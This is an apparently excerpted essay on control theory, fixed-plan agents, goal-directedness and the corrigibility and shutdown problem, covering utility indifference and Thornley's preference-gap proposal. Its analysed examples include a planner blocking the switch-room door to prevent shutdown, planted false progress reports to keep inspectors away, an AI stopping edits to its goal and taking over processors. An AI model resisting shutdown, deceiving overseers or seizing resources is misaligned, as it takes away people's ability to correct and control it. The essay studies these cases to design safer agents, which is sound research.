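The proof treats a controller that has taken a reading as an open-loop controller with fewer possible starting states. The reading lowers the entropy by *I*(*X*; *C*) on average, and any action the controller then takes lowers the remaining entropy by at most Δ*H*(open). Someone without the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone with it, so the total reduction can't exceed the sum of these two terms. The open-loop limit has to hold for every starting distribution because an action that does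 little for the original range of states may do much more for the range left after a reading.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a single bit and two actions, "keep" and "flip". Suppose the bit is a switch, equally likely to be on or off, and the goal is to finish with it off. Without a sensor, neither action helps, because the switch is still on half the time afterwards. A controller with a sensor can flip the switch when the sensor reads "on" and keep it when the sensor reads "off".

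| Sensor | Chance that the switch ends off | Entropy left, in bits | Reduction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0 | 1 |

With the sensor that errs 10% of the time, the switch has a 0.1 probability of ending up on. The remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, so the reduction is 0.53 bits. The sensor's mutual information with the switch is also 0.53 bits, so no controller with these two actions could use the sensor to reduce the entropy further.

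To reach a goal, a controller has to narrow the range of outcomes to the right ones. Reducing entropy is not enough, because entropy only measures how widely the outcomes are spread. The sensor that is always wrong removes all the uncertainty but leaves every switch on, and a controller that drops every girder in exactly the same part of the river also reduces entropy without reaching its goal.

Larger tasks require more information. If 20 independent switches all have to end off, a controller without a sensor succeeds about once in a million attempts. With the sensor that errs 10% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. With a perfect sensor it always succeeds, but that requires all 20 bits of information, and a better list of keeps and flips can't replace them.

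Some systems are even harder to control, because every available action increases the uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, an earlier paper by Touchette and Lloyd, shows that a controller of such a system needs new information at every step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Uncertainty about the pinball that AI Impacts studied grows fivefold at each bounce, so a controller would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. In the 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a number that jumps about chaotically between 0 and 1. From step 50 to step 150, a controller watched the number and held it at 0.7355 by making small adjustments whenever it came close to that value. When they switched the controller off, the number immediately began to jump about again.

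### Plans that work without looking

Suppose the switch has a third action, "press off", which leaves it off whether it was on or off before. The controller can now remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because they bring several starting states to the same final state. The bound still holds, but someone who finds the switch off can no longer infer that the controller looked at it.

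A planner can sometimes build a list out of such actions. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) describes conformant planning as the search for a sequence of actions that is guaranteed to reach the goal from every possible starting state, however the actions' uncertain effects turn out. In its example, one of two packages contains a bomb. An agent can defuse the bomb by dunking its package in a toilet, but only if the toilet isn't clogged, and dunking a package may clog it. The agent doesn't know which package has the bomb or whether the toilet is already clogged. The goal is to defuse the bomb and leave the toilet clear.

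The sequence "flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second package, flush" always works. At the start there are four possibilities, since the bomb may be in either package and the toilet may be clogged or clear. After the last flush there are two, and both satisfy the goal, although the agent never finds out which package had the bomb.

A conformant plan may be short but very hard to find, and an observer who receives only the plan doesn't see the search that produced it. According to *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014), the most common method is to search for a path through sets of states, where each set contains every state that might be the true one at that point. Thirty possible states can form about a billion such sets.

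For some problems, no fixed sequence of actions is guaranteed to reach the goal. In *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a security robot has to make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window is closed, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock would lock an unlocked window but unlock a locked one. As in the earlier example of the switch with "keep" and "flip", the robot has to check the lock before deciding whether to flip it.

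The result depends on what the robot may attempt. Conformant planning allows an action only if its preconditions hold in every state the agent might be in. Suppose instead that pushing up a locked window or flipping the lock on an open one had no effect. The robot could then push the window up, flip the lock, pull the window down, and flip the lock again. A window that started closed but unlocked would open, stay open, close and lock, while one that started locked would stay locked, unlock, stay closed and lock again. Similarly, ten reliable chops will fell any tree in Belle's example if none is thicker than ten units and swinging an axe at empty air is harmless.

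Brute force often lets a fixed sequence of actions succeed despite missing information. A robot that knows which way is north but not where it is in a walled yard, 20 metres square, can drive 30 metres north and then 30 metres east. Its wheels will slip when it reaches each wall, but it will finish in the north-east corner. A planner that doesn't know how deep the clay is beside a river can specify 30-metre piles throughout, provided the clay is nowhere deeper than 25 metres. Most of the piles will be longer than necessary, and measuring the clay first could have saved steel.

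Isolation reduces the number of differences that a list has to overcome. In a car factory, clamps can hold every door in the same position, so a robot can make the same welds thousands of times without sensing where the door is. The clamps also dissipate errors, because they move a door that arrives a centimetre out of place into the same position as the others. Computer chips do the same with errors in voltage. Their circuits restore each signal to one of two levels before passing it on, so small errors don't add up. This is why a computer can carry out far more than 10,000 instructions in a row with almost no risk of a mistake.

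### Which tasks leave a list to know

The bridge machine could therefore work on a site that people have prepared well enough. They would have to survey the ground, hold back the river, keep everybody away, and stack identical girders in racks that guide each one into position. They might also fit guides to the piers so a girder that arrives slightly crooked still slides into place. The engineer could then have a complete list of actions that was likely to work. She could also have a complete list for an ordinary riverbank, but she would have little reason to expect it to produce a bridge, because of floods and late deliveries.

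Where preparation is impossible, an agent can still follow a fixed list of actions between one look at its surroundings and the next. If each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them work falls to 99% after ten actions and to 90% after about 105. An observer could have an exact copy of each list. But if the agent replans after every look, as many current AI agents do, the observer can't have the next list until the agent has seen the results of the last one.

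For jobs such as felling a tree or driving to a given place, there may be no fixed list of actions that works. A person can still know the robot's whole policy, which may be only two or three lines long. But to predict what the robot will do on a given day, she also needs to know things like how thick the tree is or whether someone will shove the robot.

Research is harder to predict if Soares is right that a workable research plan has to contain a reasoner. Someone with a copy of the plan might see the first few experiments in full, followed by a line such as "study the results and decide what to try next". To predict the work after that, they would need to know how the reasoner would respond to results that nobody had seen yet.

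## Where the pursuit of the goal lies

When a research plan contains a reasoner, the reasoner is still choosing actions while the work goes on. The bridge machine's actions were all chosen before it took the first one. It still produces a bridge, but it's unclear whether it pursues that goal or only carries out steps that result in a bridge. If the machine doesn't pursue the goal, something else may, and anyone who wants to change the goal has to know what that is.

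### The disturbance test and the digger wasp

The usual way to test whether an agent pursues a goal is to put an obstacle in its way, or remove something it needs, and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to move toward the goal again. A dog that finds the kitchen door shut, for example, will try the garden door. The bridge machine would fail this test because it would not adjust if a girder were missing.

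The digger wasp Sphex is the standard example of behaviour that looks purposeful until somebody disturbs it. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes inside as if to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes back inside before pulling it in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in a 1963 book on the brain and wrote that the procedure once went on for forty rounds. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

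Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, but he also described a second colony whose wasps began dragging the cricket straight in, some after only two or three rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp, which broke out of the routine after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book he probably used gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

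The most systematic test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can't skip it without learning to turn somewhere else.

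Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp was not a fixed-plan agent, because she adjusted her behaviour to reach the goal when the cricket moved. She found the cricket and brought it back forty times, and would presumably have finished the job if Fabre had stopped moving it. A fixed-plan wasp would have come out of the burrow, closed her jaws on air and gone back in with nothing. Fabre's wasp did, however, fail to drop a step that had become pointless.

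So an agent can pass the test for one disturbance and fail it for another. A chess program responds to any legal move its opponent makes, but does nothing if the opponent tips the board over. An observer who tried only moves on the board would conclude that the program pursues the goal of winning, but would conclude the opposite after only tipping the board.

### The planner, the whole system, or only a description

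One answer is that the pursuit lies in the planner. Suppose two bridge machines have identical lists. A planner found the first by searching for a list that ends in a bridge, and a random number generator produced the second by luck. The machines respond identically to every disturbance, so if pursuit lay behind one bridge and not the other, it must lie in how the lists came about. The planner also passes a disturbance test, because if its survey had shown a wider river, it would have returned a different list that still ended in a bridge. The random number generator's output would not have depended on the survey.

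On this answer, the behaviour adjusts to obstacles, but only to those the planner foresaw, and only during planning. The pursuit may therefore end before the work starts. If the planner was a firm that has since closed, there may be nobody still trying to build the bridge when the machine completes it.

A second answer is that the planner and the machine pursue the goal together. This works best when the planner is still running. Suppose a planning program studies photographs of the site every night and sends the machine a new list every morning. The machine can't respond to a missing girder until the next list arrives, and the program can't replace the girder without the machine. But if a thief takes a girder on Tuesday, the two together may well have replaced it by Thursday. An observer who tests only the machine will miss this, so she has to decide what to include in the system she tests.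 In the original thought experiment, including the planner makes no difference during the work, because the planner receives no information from the site.

The third answer is that pursuit is only a way of describing behaviour. Economists and decision theorists often describe an agent as maximising a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way things could go. The trouble is that such a function exists for any behaviour at all. Let *a*₁\*, …, *a*ₙ\* be the actions on the machine's list, and define

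*U*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = the number of steps *i* at which *aᵢ* = *aᵢ*\*.

The bridge machine scores 10,000, the maximum. A machine that throws every girder into the river also gets a perfect score on the function built from its own list, and so does a stone whose every "action" is to lie still. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour.

Allowing only functions of the final outcome doesn't help much. One could give a score of 1 to every outcome that the list leads to from any starting point, including outcomes with girders in the river, and 0 to everything else. The description becomes informative only if somebody proposes a short function in advance and lets new cases count against it. For example, the function "1 if a bridge stands at the end, 0 otherwise" predicts that an agent able to replace a stolen girder will do so. The planner's choices fit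 this function as long as the survey is right, but the machine's behaviour after a theft doesn't. Once the descriptive answer is testable, it depends on the same experiments as the other two answers.

### Soares on wanting, and Christiano's reply

In 2023 Soares argued that success at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. His first premise is that a long task in a large world involves obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. His second is that a system can succeed in such a world only if it notices each obstacle, finds a way past it and returns to the same target. If it switched targets at every obstacle, it would rarely hit the original one. As his third premise, he defines wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" as bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

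He makes no claim about feelings. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and grants that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so even a chess program has a little of it.

Soares adds two claims that describe most of the danger. The first, for which he says he gives even less argument, is that a system trained to achieve something may end up wanting something else. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. The second is that a system good at removing obstacles will treat an operator who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

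He calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and given his definition it nearly is. The second premise, however, could turn out to be false. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides a little evidence on it. In preliminary results, AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. But scores on three other simple tests also had correlations above 0.8, as one would expect if better models did better at nearly everything. And a high score on either kind of test doesn't show whether an agent has a target of its own.

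One commenter accepted Soares's argument for tasks full of surprises but doubted that it applied to design. An engineer designing a bridge at a desk doesn't have to deal with surprises from the river. This matters for the fixed-plan agent because its planner does the designing. Another commenter suspected that a program able to design something as hard as a fusion plant would have to foresee obstacles and revise its plans much as an agent does, only in a simulation. If so, the planner does the kind of thinking that worries Soares even though it doesn't carry out the plan.

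Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed an experiment that changes the question instead of moving an obstacle. Suppose a system is good at saying which action would maximise the expected amount of X. If it is just as good at answering the same question about Y, its skill with X was no sign that it wanted X. For example, a planning program that returns a plan for a bridge when asked for one might do the same for a jetty. It would find ways round obstacles in both cases, so it might count as wanting whatever people last asked for, but they could then change what it wants by asking for something else.

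Christiano objects that arguments for danger need a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can neither control nor test. He thinks Soares's argument is persuasive because it shifts from the weak sense of wanting to the strong one. He also thought that language models were already doing increasingly long tasks without the strong kind, and that people who had expected otherwise should change their minds. He does expect more powerful systems to want things more often, but for a different reason. A system trained to get high reward in many situations may come to want the reward, or something that regularly comes with it.

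A defender of Soares replied that a system which wants whatever people ask for would be very safe, but would still want things. On this view, whether people can see and change its wants is a separate question. This is a fair reading of what Soares defined, but it weakens his thesis. Success at long tasks would show that a system has a target, but not that its operators couldn't change that target.

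Others in the discussion tried to answer Christiano by considering a model together with the program that runs it. Suppose a small program repeatedly prompts a language model with "What should be done next to get the bridge built?" and carries out each answer. The model by itself will help with a jetty just as readily, but the combined system keeps working around obstacles to building a bridge because of one line in the program. To redirect the system, the engineer has to edit that line. If the model is good enough at finding ways to get bridges built, one of its answers might be to keep her from editing the line, since the edit would stop the bridge from being built. Christiano's experiment on the model wouldn't rule this out, because it tests how the model responds to a new question, not whether the combined system would prevent someone from asking one. Whether a model would ever give that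 answer presumably depends on how people trained it.

A system might also reach a distant goal even though none of its parts aims that far ahead. One commenter imagined an AI doing a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. The AI might learn to care only about the next rating, leaving the person to judge what helps in the long run. The commenter acknowledged that such a system might perform worse than one trained on the final result.

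### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

Most systems fall somewhere between an agent with a fixed plan and one that works everything out afresh. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen and a sceptic called Matt, describes this range as a spectrum. At one end, a program repeats a memorised action sequence. At the other, an algorithm chooses each action on the spot by reasoning backward from its target outcome. In between, a system memorises more general patterns, so it can cope with new situations that resemble old ones. A builder who has learned "when a pile sinks, drive a longer one" can handle more riverbanks than the bridge machine, but may not know what to do about a different problem.

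Matt accepts the spectrum but denies that a system has a single position on it. The same system might choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It might also know how to break into a server and take over its processors, but never consider doing so to finish a research project. He thinks training could produce a very useful researcher with gaps like this.

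Gillen doubts that the gaps would last. Research constantly requires a system to notice that it lacks something, work out where to get it, and go and get it. He argues that a system that has practised this in thousands of settings would do the same when it lacks computing power. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any really novel six-month project that are further from the training data than taking over the processors would be. Matt has no refutation but doesn't accept the conclusion. He points out that a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name her son when given only her name. Whether a system can retrieve a fact depends on how it learned it, so a habit of looking for useful knowledge may work well in some directions and badly in others.

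They also disagree about what greater ability consists of. Gillen expects it to come with more planning on the spot, because memorised solutions are least useful against obstacles nobody has met before. Matt thinks a system may improve mainly by memorising better things. For example, two chess programs can run the same search, but one that judges positions well from experience will behave much more like a player determined to win than one that uses crude rules.

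Their discussion shows a difficulty in applying the disturbance test. Gillen says that to tell whether an agent is planning or repeating something it learned, an observer has to know a good deal about its history and see it overcome many different obstacles that are new to it. If a machine replaces a stolen girder, it may have worked out what to do, or it may be following instructions that its planner wrote in case of theft.

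### Whether steering implies an inner search

It is harder to determine what the test shows about an agent's internal structure. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks for a theorem that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, then it very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. This probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or more strongly optimised.

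Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. It doesn't have to try out every possible action. Apart from random noise, the rest of the system interacts with this part only through the goal going in and the plan coming out. The planner that wrote the bridge machine's list would qualify if it accepted other goals too, but might not if it could only plan bridges.

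A reader pointed out that the first version of the problem should have included the word "robustly". Without it, the bridge machine would be a counterexample, since it turns a riverbank into a bridge with no model and no search. A commenter suggested a similar case, a computer with no planner that is programmed to wait 24 hours and then take over many other machines through a flaw in their software. Another commenter replied that this stops working as soon as someone repairs the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another flaw.

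Other proposed counterexamples are harder to deal with. A nuclear bomb produces much the same result almost anywhere, because hardly anything can withstand it. To exclude it, a commenter suggested requiring that the actions fit the starting situation. Natural selection adapts to new obstacles over generations, but it's unclear whether it has a model of anything. Another example is an algorithm that keeps adjusting a plan against thousands of randomly chosen models of the world, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. According to the commenter who proposed it, the algorithm would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a separate model, but nobody could find that agent's overall picture of the world in the algorithm's memory. The algorithm would also need more computation, so efficient systems might still have to keep the plan and the model separate.

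Wentworth was stating a conjecture and had no proof of it. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the version Wentworth discusses, had offered $5,000 for a proof. Existing theorems that an agent behaves *as if* it had a model or a utility function don't count as proof, because they concern only behaviour. Touchette and Lloyd proved a bound which shows that a controller may need information about a system, but that information need not be a model. For example, a single wire from a sensor to a lever is enough to turn a switch off whenever it is on.

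A complete conditional plan could do the same for a complicated task, passing every disturbance test its author had prepared for without searching for anything. The best reason to expect something else inside a capable system is that such plans soon become too large to store, so a system that handles as many cases has to compress them. Wentworth expects a proof to use this fact. But compression by itself doesn't guarantee a search process, because a few short rules may also be enough.

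### Changing what the machine aims at

Suppose the engineer gains access to the bridge machine's memory and wants a jetty instead of a bridge. She can change line 6,000, but the machine won't adjust the other lines to suit, because nothing in it connects them with a purpose. She would have to work out a new list herself, which would make her the planner. If the original planning program still exists and can accept a different goal, she can use it to plan the jetty. If it can plan only bridges, or the firm that wrote the list has closed, she needs another planner.

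She may not even be able to infer the planner's goal from the list. Suppose a council's program searched for the safest bridge and specified 30-metre piles throughout because nobody knew how deep the clay was, while a steel merchant's program searched for the bridge that would use the most steel and specified the same piles.

Even if the two lists were identical, the engineer could tell the programs' aims apart by giving each program a survey that shows solid rock two metres down and asking for a new list. The council's program would probably shorten the piles, while the merchant's would look for another way to use the steel. But she can do this only if she has the programs as well as the list.

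## Whether an agent with a fixed plan can behave as specified

An engineer who has only the machine's list may be unable to tell what its planner was aiming at, but she can still ask whether the machine will keep to the rules of the site. Suppose the council sets four rules:

- Never run the pile driver between ten at night and six in the morning.
- Never let the river flood the gardens upstream.
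- Stop when somebody presses the red button.
- Report truthfully every evening how much of the bridge is standing.

The pile-driver rule forbids an action, the garden rule forbids a state of the world, the button rule requires a response to a signal, and the reporting rule requires truthful reports on how the work is going.

### Forbidden actions and forbidden states

The engineer can check the pile-driver rule by reading the list. Every line has a starting time, so a short program could search for pile driving at night. If it finds none, the machine will follow the rule whatever happens on the site, because a flood or late delivery can't add a line to the list. A policy takes longer to check because she would have to look at every branch. For example, a branch used only after a late delivery might schedule pile driving at midnight to make up the lost time.

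Some rules that seem to forbid an action, such as "Never swing a load over the footpath", really forbid a state. Action 4,312 in the plan is only a quarter turn to the left. Whether that turn swings the girder over the footpath depends on where the machine is standing, and by then a worn wheel may have carried the machine four metres too far.

To check the garden rule, the engineer needs a theory of how the river behaves as well as the list. She also has to check every stage of the work, since a temporary dam might flood the gardens on Wednesday and be gone by Friday. If she thinks the river could start the week at any of 20 levels, she has to check 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 situations. A planner can make this easier by leaving a wide margin, for example by keeping half the channel open at every stage.

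The wording of such a rule matters too. If a storm floods the gardens, a machine that stood idle all week has kept the rule "never cause a flood" but broken "never let the river flood the gardens". Keeping the stricter rule might require opening a sluice when the water rises. A machine with no gauge can't tell when the water is rising, but its list could have it open the sluice on Monday and leave it open.

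### Why a list can't obey a button

No fixed list of actions can satisfy the button rule. Let *f*(*t*) be the machine's action at time *t*, and imagine two worlds that are the same up to time *k*, when somebody presses the button in one of them but not the other. Some of the work still remains in both. The rule requires *f*(*k* + 1) to be "halt" in the world with the press and the next step of the work in the world without it. But the machine's action depends only on the time, so *f*(*k* + 1) is the same in both worlds and breaks the rule in at least one of them.

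Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the machine halts at that moment with probability *q*, it obeys with probability *q* in the world with the press and 1 − *q* in the world without it, so its chance of obeying can't exceed 50% in both. A list can satisfy the rule only if one of the two worlds is impossible. If everyone has agreed that the press will come at noon on Wednesday, the planner can include a halt at that time.

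The same proof applies to most progress reports if we replace the press with the collapse of a pier and the halt with the message "the pier is down". A planner can put messages in the list, so line 3,000 might be "send the message that the northern pier is complete". But the machine will send it even if a flood has carried the pier off, so the engineer learns nothing about the pier from it. The machine can truthfully report its progress through the list, for example that it has attempted 2,999 actions, because it can't reach line 3,000 any other way.

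A false message from this machine isn't a lie in the ordinary sense, since the machine has no information to hide. But the planner might have had some. If the planner expected the pier to be crooked by the time the machine sent the message, and expected an honest report to bring inspectors, it may have put the false message in the list to keep them away.

A machine can obey the button with very little extra equipment. Let *b* be 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The machine needs only the policy

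π(*t*, *b*) = halt if *b* = 1, and *aₜ* if *b* = 0.

This policy branches before every action, but all the branches lead to the same instruction, so the engineer has only one more line to read. A relay between the machine's memory and its motors would be enough to implement it. The engineer could still predict what the arm will be doing at three o'clock on Thursday, provided nobody has pressed the button. An agent can therefore become much easier to stop while remaining almost as easy to predict.

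### Stopping the machine by force

Without the relay, the engineer can still stop the machine by cutting its power. The proof doesn't rule this out, because a power cut works whether or not the machine responds to anything. But a machine that halts on command can lower its load first, whereas a power cut during action 4,312 may leave a girder hanging four metres up. The girder will stay there only if the brakes hold without power, as they do on many cranes, where springs close the brakes when the electricity is cut.

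Restarting the machine may also cause trouble. Its actions have starting times, so if its clock runs on a battery and the power returns after two hours, the machine will skip the actions scheduled during the outage and go straight to whichever is due.

A planner could schedule pauses. After every hundred actions, the machine might put down its load and stand still for ten minutes, which would add about 17 hours to the job. The engineer could then cut the power during a pause without leaving a load in the air. The machine would pause whether or not anybody wanted to stop it, so this doesn't contradict the proof.

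Even an agent that responds to commands needs a definition of stopping. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that is ordered to shut down after it has begun putting up a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

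### Plans that withstand interference

The bridge machine can't improvise, so if the engineer walks to the switch room on Wednesday, the arm won't swing round to stop her. But its planner may have foreseen that she would go there. Action 3 might be to set a ten-tonne concrete block against the switch-room door before she arrives, which would keep her out whether or not someone reading the plan would notice the block's purpose.

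Suppose a planner picks the list with the best chance of ending in a bridge. Without the block, the bridge has a 90% chance if nobody interferes, but a 20% chance that somebody cuts the power lowers the total to 72%. Placing the block takes time, which lowers the 90% to 89%, but it also lowers the chance of a power cut to 2%. The total is then 87%, so the planner includes the block even if it has no hostility to the engineer and no wish to keep the machine running.

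A planner whose model covers only the ground and the river would leave the block out, because it would compare 90% without the block to 89% with it. A planner that gave enough credit for stopping on request would also leave it out. Soares and colleagues prove a general result: an action that has some drawback but makes shutdown less likely is worth taking whenever the score for shutting down is below a certain threshold. If a finished bridge scores 1, the threshold in this example is about 0.85. Half a bridge isn't useful enough to score that highly, so the planner's designers would have to count obedience as a kind of success.

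Selection can also favour the block even if nobody foresees any interference. Suppose a firm tries out many lists on real sites and copies the ones that finish. At first, 10% of the lists happen to leave something heavy against the switch-room door. With the same chances as before, their share rises to about 12% after one round, 43% after ten and 84% after twenty. If nobody cuts the power during the trials, or if the firm repeats every interrupted trial, the lists with the block do slightly worse and their share falls.

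A more general argument concerns goals chosen at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms that offer further choices. If the agent could end up in any of six states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be best for its goal, then shutdown is best only one time in six. The bridge planner's goal isn't random, but it also requires the machine to keep running. The planner wouldn't necessarily go to extremes to ensure this, since a concrete block may be enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that the argument leads to catastrophe only if agents regard the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown.

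### The shutdown problem

An agent that responds to its surroundings can obey a button, but it can also notice that someone is about to press it. Soares and colleagues therefore ask how to build an agent that is corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators stop, correct or change it without resisting or deceiving them. They treat the shutdown button as the simplest case, and set five conditions for the agent's utility function:

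1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It leads the agent to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal task.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. An agent with a fixed plan would take the same last action whether or not they had pressed it. An agent that responds to what it sees can follow the utility function *U*ₙ if they haven't pressed it and *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down, if they have.

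The difficulty is that the agent chooses its first action before it knows which function will apply. If shutdown scores too little, the agent has a reason to block the button, as the planner did with the concrete block. If shutdown scores too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that the programmers press it. The designers could make the two scores equal, but the scores wouldn't stay equal for long. A flood would make the bridge less likely to be finished and shutdown more attractive, while an early delivery of steel would do the opposite.

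A technique called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps the scores equal by adding a correction to *U*ₛ after each possible first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*].

E stands for expected value. The first term compensates the agent for the value it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. The agent then shuts down when somebody presses the button, and won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues show that before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues its task and believes nobody will press the button.

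That belief causes new problems. If the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project, it won't spend any time making the machinery obey the shutdown button, because it plans as if nobody will ever press it. The agent may also try to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will decide whether it gets a score of 10 or 0. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent evaluates its options as if it did.

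Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still open. One later proposal accepts the agent's interest in being switched off and tries to use it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that such agents needn't manipulate people into shutting them down. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent which shuts itself down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but not very useful, because it never does its task.

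### Thornley's proposal

By 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving the agent preferences with gaps, and in a 2025 paper he worked out how such an agent would behave. An agent that gives every outcome a number is neutral between stopping and continuing only when the two numbers are equal, so a small change to either one ends the neutrality. If the agent's preferences have a gap there instead, it can still prefer neither option after a small change. For example, a woman may have no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and still have none if the hotel by the sea takes ten euros off the price. She would still choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical weeks by the sea.

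Thornley uses the word "trajectory" for a possible life of the agent, which ends when it shuts down. His main condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses that option over another, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A bridge-building agent that satisfies POST would reliably choose to lay ten sections of deck in two days over eight in two days, but it would choose at random between laying ten sections in two days and one section in one day.

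Outside training, an agent can rarely be certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options is a lottery that gives some probability to every length. Thornley extends POST to lotteries that have no lengths in common, and adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several prizes won't give anything up to change their odds. From these conditions he derives Neutrality, the result that the agent never gives anything up just to make one length more likely and another less likely.

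A stronger result, Neutrality+, also determines what the agent does when one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. Let *uₗ*(*X*) be the expected utility of option *X* if shutdown comes after *l* steps. When two options allow the same lengths, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* if

Σ *uₗ*(*X*) > Σ *uₗ*(*Y*),

where each sum runs over all those lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent ignores any effect its choice has on them. To derive this, Thornley assumes that the agent follows the standard axioms of expected utility when it compares options of a single length, and that its preferences are transitive. He also needs a common scale for utilities at different lengths. Designers could set this scale in training, for example to make long runs count for more.

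Suppose the agent's utility is the number of deck sections it lays, and it learns that the engineer will probably cut its power tonight. It can lay five sections today and leave the switch room alone, or spend part of the day blocking the switch room door and lay only four. If it is still running tomorrow, it will lay five more either way.

| Option | If shutdown comes tonight | If shutdown comes tomorrow night | Expected sections | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
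|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door alone | 5 (probability 90%) | 10 (probability 10%) | 5.5 | 15 |
| Block the door | 4 (probability 10%) | 9 (probability 90%) | 8.5 | 13 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of sections would block the door. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves the door alone, because it would lay one fewer section at either length if it blocked it. It doesn't choose at random, since both options give some probability to both lengths. The agent can still invest in the future. If it could spend today building a tool and then lay 18 sections tomorrow, its sum would be 0 + 18 = 18, and it would build the tool.

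Thornley proves that an agent which meets his conditions never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, it could instead allow shutdown and do at least as well at every length and better at one. He thinks this is nearly always the case, because resisting uses time and materials that the agent could have used for its task. An exception is an agent that stacks girders against the switch-room door because that is the most convenient place for them. Thornley proposes having several switches, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

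The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Thornley's method lowers the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent therefore does best by varying the length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test of this method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay the end of the game. The agents learned to randomise almost evenly between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. These grids are much simpler than a building site, so the results are only early evidence.

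### What the proposal costs

Thorstad's main objection is that these agents give up too much performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that chooses the length evenly at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The agent similarly ignores that its actions affect how long it can keep working.

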